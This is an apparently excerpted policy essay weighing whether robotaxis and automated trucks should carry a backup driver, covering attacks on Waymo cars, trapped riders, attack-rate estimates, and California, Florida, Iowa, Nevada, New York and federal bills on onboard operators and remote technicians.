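On July 11, 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy intersection in East Hollywood and tore parts off it until police arrested him. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports that his motive was unknown and that it was unclear whether anyone was inside the car.

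Denver police believe one man has egged Waymos about 30 times since the company began service there in September (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He sometimes blocked the cars first, using his own car or traffic cones. His motive is unclear, though his car belonged to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hail drivers.

A count of attacks should leave out the empty Waymo that burned in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. It had driven over a lit firework, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026).

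The cars that were burned in Chinatown and Los Angeles were empty. Some people who would burn an empty car would probably hesitate if someone were inside, which is the best support in these cases for the claim that backup drivers deter crime. But a rider might deter them as much as a backup driver would.

An occupant does not reliably protect a vehicle either. A Waymo rider told Reuters that a crowd in San Francisco aimed fireworks at the car with the rider inside the day after the Chinatown fire, according to TechHQ's *Death of an innocent?*. Later in 2024, police arrested a man they suspected of slashing tyres on driverless cars. He had also vandalised five occupied vehicles on the day of his arrest, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

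### Riders in a car that won't move

Driverless cars stop when a person is close by, so anyone can trap the riders by standing in the way. In February 2024, a man tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo with a couple inside (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). He walked away after a few minutes. Later that year, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of its rider, Amina Green. After they moved, the car did not move until she pressed a support button, according to KQED.

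Some later attacks were more violent. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and yelled that he wanted to kill the three riders for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that the riders called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. About six minutes into the attack, bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

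In May 2026, two men attacked a Waymo in San Francisco for about ten minutes and shattered the windshield while a rider, Sherman Watson, sat in the front passenger seat. He couldn't sound the horn or get Waymo's staff to move the car, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

In both cases, a driver could have sounded the horn, and might also have reversed, steered around the attacker or left as soon as he moved to the side of the car. The Star says a taxi driver would have driven away in the January case. That seems plausible against one man who kept moving around the car, but less so against a group. In Los Angeles in 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo and banged on its windows for about five minutes. A driver there might have been just as stuck, or might have run somebody over while trying to get out.

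Getting riders away from an attack is a different benefit from deterring one, and it requires someone who can drive. These attacks lasted minutes, so a remote driver could do it, as with the badly stopped Waymos.

Waymo has good reason to be cautious about moving a car with someone beside it, since a mistake could injure the attacker or a bystander. Sounding the horn doesn't carry that risk, and Waymo could let riders or remote staff do it.

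### When the driver is the danger or the victim

Some riders feel safer without a driver. Green compared herself to a sitting duck during the incident, but The Star reports that she still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where some drivers had watched videos while driving or made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the rider surrounded by the men on e-bikes, thought a driver might have panicked, made the situation worse or forced him to hand over his wallet.

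Removing the driver also removes a possible victim. The man with the revolver in Chandler would have endangered nobody inside an empty van.

Weighing these risks requires knowing how often strangers trap or attack riders, how often a driver would prevent it, and how often drivers assault riders. Suppose that strangers trap riders on 10 trips in a million and that a driver would get them away in half of these cases. If all the incidents were equally serious, riders would be safer with a driver only if drivers assaulted riders on fewer than 5 trips in a million. Any attacks on drivers would be another reason not to have one.

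These numbers are invented, and a few riders' accounts can't replace them. Assault rates from ordinary ride-hailing would help, but they might overstate the danger from backup drivers, who are trained employees and may have a camera on them for the whole shift.

### Why nobody can compare the attack rates

No one seems to have published rates of attacks per mile for staffed and driverless vehicles, but a very rough estimate is possible for Chandler. Around the end of 2018, Waymo said its vans were driving more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. At 25,000 miles a day, they would have driven about 18 million miles in two years, and the 21 attacks would come to about 1.2 per million miles. The true rate was probably higher, because Waymo's fleet was growing and the 21 attacks don't include those in Tempe.

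At a rate of 1.2 attacks per million miles, Waymo's vehicles would have been attacked a little over 300 times in 271.3 million driverless miles. News reports describe far fewer attacks, but they mostly cover those that somebody filmed or that did serious damage. The Chandler count of 21 attacks came from police files and included thrown rocks. If reporters had covered attacks in Chandler only when a video went viral, they might have found two or three.

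Repeat offenders make the attack counts even harder to interpret. The San Francisco tyre-slashing suspect faced about 20 charges over driverless cars, and the Denver man's 30 eggings outnumber all the attacks that Chandler police recorded in two years. One person can therefore make a city seem more hostile to automated vehicles than it is, whether or not the cars have backup drivers.

The fleets also differ in ways unrelated to staffing. The Chandler vans were prototypes in a suburb, and they often parked for long periods outside people's homes. Most of the driverless cars in these reports were carrying the public through the centers of large cities, some at night and through crowds. People in Chandler were angry about experiments on their streets, while the Los Angeles fires happened during protests about immigration. Any of these differences could explain a higher attack rate on driverless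 cars, if there is one.

A company could solve this by assigning backup drivers at random, as with crash rates. Suppose that driverless cars are attacked 1.2 times per million miles and that a backup driver halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the company would need about 50 attacks on the driverless cars and 25 on the staffed ones, or roughly 40 million miles of each. Waymo's fleet covers 4 million driverless miles a week, according to Stumpf, so the driverless half would take about ten weeks. But at 100 miles a shift, the staffed half would take 400,000 shifts.

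Even this experiment might exaggerate the benefit if vandals attacked the empty cars instead. Repeat offenders would also make the result less certain than calculated.

It would be much cheaper for companies to publish details of every attack their cameras record, including the city, month, mileage and who was on board. That wouldn't remove the differences between fleets, but it would show how common attacks are and how many involve riders.

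None of these incidents involved a truck, so they also provide no evidence on whether a driver on board would protect cargo from theft.

### Cameras, remote support, prosecution and withdrawal

Companies already have other ways to deal with attacks, such as cameras. Sorman-Nilsson said he was reassured that the Waymo's cameras were recording the men around him. But a recording deters people only if they expect somebody to use it. Denver police had photos and video of the man with the eggs and had identified his car, but they had not charged him by early December. A spokesperson for the district attorney's office said that there had been no damage and so probably no crime. Waymo disagrees, because it had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning.

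Waymo has sometimes withheld recordings. Chandler police wrote that it was often unwilling to provide video, though the company said it had given them photos and videos when it reported attacks. After the attack in May 2026, Waymo refused to give Watson the video. According to Barmann, the police can't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wants to press charges. A rider who feared for his life therefore depends on Waymo to press charges. Waymo has to consider the privacy of bystanders its cameras film, but it could still give the police the recording of any attack on a car with a rider inside.

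Remote support helps riders more than it deters attackers. Staff can stay on the phone and call the police, and Waymo advises riders to remain in the car unless they urgently need to get out. That advice is sensible while the doors and windows hold. Gazetteer SF reports that a man waved a knife at a rider in a stopped Waymo in San Francisco and then walked away. The advice is less reassuring once someone has started to break the windshield.

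Prosecution seems most promising against repeat offenders. Besides the tyre-slashing suspect, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 over four attacks on Waymos. If a few people commit much of the vandalism, one arrest could prevent more of it than a backup driver in one car. But in Chandler, backup drivers told police in several cases that Waymo preferred not to prosecute, and the Jeep's driver received only a warning. The company denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. Prosecution is probably less effective against a crowd, whose members may not expect the police to identify them.

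Companies can also withdraw their cars from an area. Waymo stopped serving downtown Los Angeles the day after the fires. In Chandler, a drunk man stood in front of a van in August 2018, and the employee inside told police that the company would rather stop sending vehicles there.

Withdrawing cars from an area protects them and their riders immediately, but residents lose the service and the attackers get what they wanted. It is much easier to justify for a few hours around a protest or street festival than for a whole neighbourhood. Lunar New Year's date is known years in advance, so Waymo might have avoided the Chinatown fire by keeping its cars off a few blocks for one evening.

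## Who requires a person on board, and on what grounds

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person on board every heavy automated vehicle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A third bill, on delivery vehicles, stalled in the state senate in 2025. Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced all three bills, and unions supported them to protect jobs as well as safety.

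### California's three bills

The 2023 bill, AB 316, and the nearly identical AB 2286 covered automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), from large delivery trucks to tractor-trailers. Under both, a company could test or use such a vehicle on public roads only with a "human safety operator" on board. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024) defines this as someone who is trained to operate and shut off the vehicle and meets all the usual qualifications for driving it.

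That definition doesn't specify where the operator sits, how long a shift lasts or whether anyone checks that the operator is watching the road. Uber's driver in Tempe had completed her training and was in the car, so a rule like this would not have prevented that crash.

Aguiar-Curry argued that robotaxis had already blocked traffic and driven through emergency scenes, and that heavier vehicles could kill more people. The committee's figures support the point about weight, since 83% of people killed in large-truck crashes are outside the truck. This is a good reason to be stricter with trucks, but it doesn't show how many crashes a backup driver would prevent.

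The Teamsters also argued that AB 316 would keep truck drivers employed for years, according to Transport Topics' *California Bill Would Keep Drivers in Autonomous Cabs* (2023). Ariel Wolf, a lawyer for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, called the bill "a total shutdown of a multibillion-dollar industry in California". Wolf objected that it had no end date. The DMV would report on the technology after about five years, but the requirement would continue until the legislature voted to remove it.

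"Shutdown" exaggerates what the bill would have done, because companies could still have run automated trucks with a driver. But Wolf had a point about the business case. A company that still pays a driver saves no wages, so it has little reason to invest in sensors and software unless it expects to remove the driver eventually. Under AB 316, a company with excellent evidence of safety might have waited indefinitely for the legislature to vote. Lawmakers could have answered this objection by writing criteria for removing the driver into the bill, or by having the requirement expire unless they renewed it.

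In his 2023 veto message, Newsom wrote that the DMV already had the authority to regulate heavy vehicles and was preparing rules. He also told the state's labour agency to study the effect on jobs. In his 2024 message, he added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles, that California was the only state actively prohibiting them, and that the bill's supporters had not accepted his amendments. He didn't argue in either message that trucks would be safe without drivers.

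The main disagreement was over who should decide when vehicles can run without a backup driver. The Assembly Committee on Transportation gave lawmakers some reason to distrust the DMV, which had often let robotaxi companies expand within weeks of serious incidents.

AB 33, the 2025 bill, had no weight limit. It would have banned driverless delivery of goods to homes, and to businesses for their own use or for retail sale. The fine would have been $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for each later one, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025). The Teamsters cited a poll in which 79% of Californians supported human operators in self-driving delivery vehicles, Safety+Health reported in *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles*.

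The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025) questions why the bill would ban a small driverless car from delivering goods when a driverless taxi may carry a person. A safety reason is hard to see, since carrying groceries doesn't make a car more dangerous to pedestrians. The bill makes more sense as protection for delivery drivers' jobs, although robotaxis threaten taxi drivers' jobs in the same way.

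Industry groups replied that AB 33 would "lock in" the current number of road deaths, because automated vehicles don't drive drunk or fall asleep. But AB 33 would have allowed the same software with someone watching it, so the argument holds only if paying that person would have kept companies from using automated vehicles at all.

The Assembly passed AB 33 by 57 votes to 7, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB33*, 2025). The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

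The California DMV wrote rules that have let companies apply for permits to test and deploy heavy automated vehicles since April 28, 2026. The DMV's 2025 proposal required a company to drive 500,000 miles with a human operator before testing without one, and another 500,000 miles before driverless deployment.

A mileage requirement gives the rule an end point, but 500,000 miles is too few to show that a company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. By the rule of three, a company that drove that far without a crash could claim only that its rate was below about 6 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the DMV would also need other evidence, such as counterfactual simulations.

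The new rules also let the DMV order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its vehicles under certain conditions, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Previously, the DMV could penalize a company for breaking its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit.

### Bills in other states

Lawmakers in at least four other states have proposed similar requirements. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026) and an Iowa bill (Hanson, 2026, *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills*) are the broadest, covering robotaxis as well as trucks. Safety+Health's *Nevada bill would require human operators in autonomous trucks and buses* and Autobody News describe narrower bills in Nevada and New York.

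| Bill | Vehicles covered | Person on board | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 1469 | Any carrying passengers or goods for hire, or in interstate commerce | Licensed operator who monitors the vehicle and takes control if necessary | Filed for the 2026 session |
| Iowa HF 2375 | Any in commercial use | Licensed human driver | Cleared a House subcommittee in February 2026 |
| Nevada SB 395 | Over 26,000 pounds, with more than two axles, or for eight or more passengers | Operator with a commercial licence, seated where they can take over | Referred to a Senate committee |
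| New York S.7758 | Over 10,000 pounds | Licensed driver at the wheel | Introduced in the Senate |

Florida's bill was to take effect on July 1, 2026, but Tesla was carrying riders there without staff on board in late 2026, so the requirement is evidently not in force. It is unclear what happened to the other three bills after these steps.

The Florida and Nevada bills describe the backup driver's job better than California's did. Florida's requires the operator to monitor the vehicle. Nevada's requires the operator to sit within reach of the controls, so an attendant in the back of a shuttle would not qualify.

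Protecting jobs was also an open aim in Nevada and New York. Pete Harckham, who sponsored the New York bill, cited both public safety and job security as reasons for it. The state has about 58,300 heavy-truck drivers. In Iowa, unions and trial lawyers supported HF 2375, while car industry representatives objected that it would prevent uses such as automated airport shuttles. One lawmaker who voted for the bill agreed that airports might deserve an exception.

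### A safety case instead of a driver

The federal SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a company to develop a safety case before selling an automated vehicle, but would not require a person on board. The safety case would have to explain, for example, how the vehicle detects pedestrians and emergency vehicles and how it stops safely when something fails.

*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that companies would certify their own safety cases and give them to regulators on request. States could no longer ban the sale of a vehicle that had a safety case. That might override laws requiring a driver, though Sidley thinks the wording could leave states free to regulate vehicles already in use.

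The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected in March 2026 that the SELF DRIVE Act had "no requirement that the federal government verify these plans". Its president, Todd Spencer, compared the bill with existing rules for the electronic devices that log truckers' hours (Abbott, 2026, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify*). Manufacturers certify those devices themselves, and the government has had to withdraw many of them.

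The truckers' objection seems right. American carmakers already certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, but those standards normally set measurable requirements, so a regulator can buy a car and test it. Sidley points out that the bill relies on words like "appropriately" and "sufficient", on which a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree. A safety case also depends on estimates, such as how often the software fails, and the company has an interest in making them favorable.

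Putting a driver in every truck is only one possible response to the objection that the safety evidence is unchecked. Congress could instead require an independent reviewer to approve a company's safety case before the company removes its drivers. This review would cost far less than a driver in each truck and would also catch faults that a driver couldn't correct in time.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Earlier versions in 2017 and 2021 never became law. The draft would also require companies to report the total miles they drive with the automated system on. That would be a step towards the separate totals for supervised and driverless miles that the IIHS researchers want.

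### Aurora's observer

A company may also put someone on board because a business partner asks it to. Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the software would still do all the driving and the observer was not necessary for safety.

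The observer was a temporary measure to address a particular concern about the truck. But if the company doesn't expect the observer to take over, the observer may be no better prepared for an emergency than a passenger. A "driverless" truck may still have someone in the cab, and it is unclear how many of Aurora's trucks still carry an observer.

### Stalled vehicles and first responders

A person on board could also do jobs that have little to do with preventing crashes, such as moving a stalled vehicle. On December 20, 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to stop 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

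Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That can work well when cars get stuck one at a time. But if all 1,593 stops had happened at once and each had taken an assistant five minutes to resolve, the last car would have waited nearly two hours. Backup drivers could have started moving all the cars immediately.

This is probably the best argument for having somebody in every vehicle. But that would be an expensive solution to a rare problem, since Waymo would need up to 3,000 people on duty instead of 70.

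Driverless cars also cause problems for firefighters and police on ordinary days. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. NHTSA told developers to make fixing this a priority and said it would continue to take enforcement action against those that did not address significant safety problems.

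A backup driver could follow a police officer's hand signals or back away from a fire hose. An onboard attendant with only a stop button could talk to the officer but couldn't move the car. Crash rates wouldn't capture most of this benefit, as Streetsblog notes, because a robotaxi can delay an ambulance without crashing.

### California's law on remote staff and technicians

California chose to regulate the people who support driverless vehicles from outside. Since July 2026, companies with driverless vehicles have had to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. But they had no duty to send anyone to the scene, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026).

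Newsom signed California's SB 1246 on September 30, 2026. From July 2028, it requires a company to immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" when a vehicle blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for help. The technician must be able to drive the vehicle away or tow it. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. If a vehicle interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician, a court can fine the company up to $10,000.

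The first version of the bill was much stricter. It required a technician to arrive within 10 minutes, one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and an emergency steering wheel in every vehicle. Companies replied that some stretches of California highway have more than 60 miles between exits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). At 60 mph, a technician could need an hour to reach a truck there. The final law leaves response times to DMV guidelines and drops the staffing ratio and the steering wheel requirement.

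Dropping the 1:3 ratio seems sensible. The Assembly committee cites research by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised automated vehicles best when watching about five. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and step in. But the participants watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants respond when a car needs help, so the study doesn't show that one assistant for 43 cars is too few. Response times during a large failure would be better evidence, and companies will have to give the DMV records of those times every quarter.

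The law has a weakness in disasters. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) excuses remote staff from responding immediately when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the vehicle. An earthquake could stop the cars, take down the mobile network and block the roads that technicians need. A backup driver could still move the car, so companies that operate without one should at least have to show how they would clear their cars from main roads without a network.

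### Fires and riders who need help

Truck drivers have to carry fire extinguishers, and the Assembly committee warned in its analysis of AB 2286 that removing drivers would leave fewer people on the road to put out fires. Remote staff can't put out a fire, and a technician an hour away would arrive too late. But the committee didn't estimate how many fires drivers put out, so its warning is weak support for a requirement covering every truck.

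A person on board could also help a rider who is asleep or ill. Remote staff can speak to the rider through the car, watch the cabin camera and call an ambulance, but they may be unable to tell a sleeping rider from an unconscious one. An attendant could check immediately by shaking the rider's shoulder, and could give first aid if trained.

The value of having someone on board to help in a medical emergency depends on how often emergencies happen. Waymo provides about 1.5 million rides a month in California. If one in 100,000 involved a medical emergency, a rate invented for illustration, there would be 15 a month, and the company would have to staff all 1.5 million rides to have someone present for them. The case is stronger for a service that mainly carries frail or disabled passengers, who may need help getting in and out on every trip.

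### What kind of rule each ground would justify

The risk of crashes justifies a temporary requirement for a backup driver. The requirement should end once the company's safety case no longer depends on the driver, and return if the software later performs badly. The DMV's new power to order staff back into vehicles suits this approach. A permanent requirement would need evidence that drivers still prevent more crashes than they cause once the software is mature, and Waymo's driverless record suggests that any such benefit is small.

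Current evidence on crime doesn't justify a general requirement for a person on board. The arguments for these bills that the California committees quoted were about malfunctions and jobs, not vandalism or assault. A city could reasonably require an attendant on shared shuttles for a trial period and compare assaults on routes with and without one. For parked or empty robotaxis, nearby patrols make more sense. In 2024, Newsom vetoed AB 3061, which would have made companies report when riders or safety drivers were assaulted or harassed. Lawmakers who believe staff deter crime should try to pass that bill again, since it would provide better data.

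Stalled vehicles mostly justify having staff nearby rather than on board. A technician who can reach any of 50 cars in 15 minutes will clear most blockages at a small fraction of the cost of 50 drivers. If a company repeatedly fails to send technicians in time, the DMV could require people on board until the company improves. Stalls are harder to handle on remote freeways, where nobody may be nearby, but a state could limit driverless trucks to routes where the company has stationed recovery crews.

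Protecting jobs is the only ground that could justify a permanent requirement, because drivers need wages however good the software is. But the requirement might work mainly by making automation unprofitable, as Wolf warned. Truckers would then keep their current jobs, and the public would lose any safety benefit from automated trucks. Some people would accept that trade, while others would prefer to limit how many driverless trucks a company can add each year, or to tax those trucks and pay for retraining.

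Lawmakers who want to require a person on board to protect jobs should give that as their reason. If they present the requirement as a safety measure, their case gets weaker every time the software improves, even though drivers still need their wages just as much.
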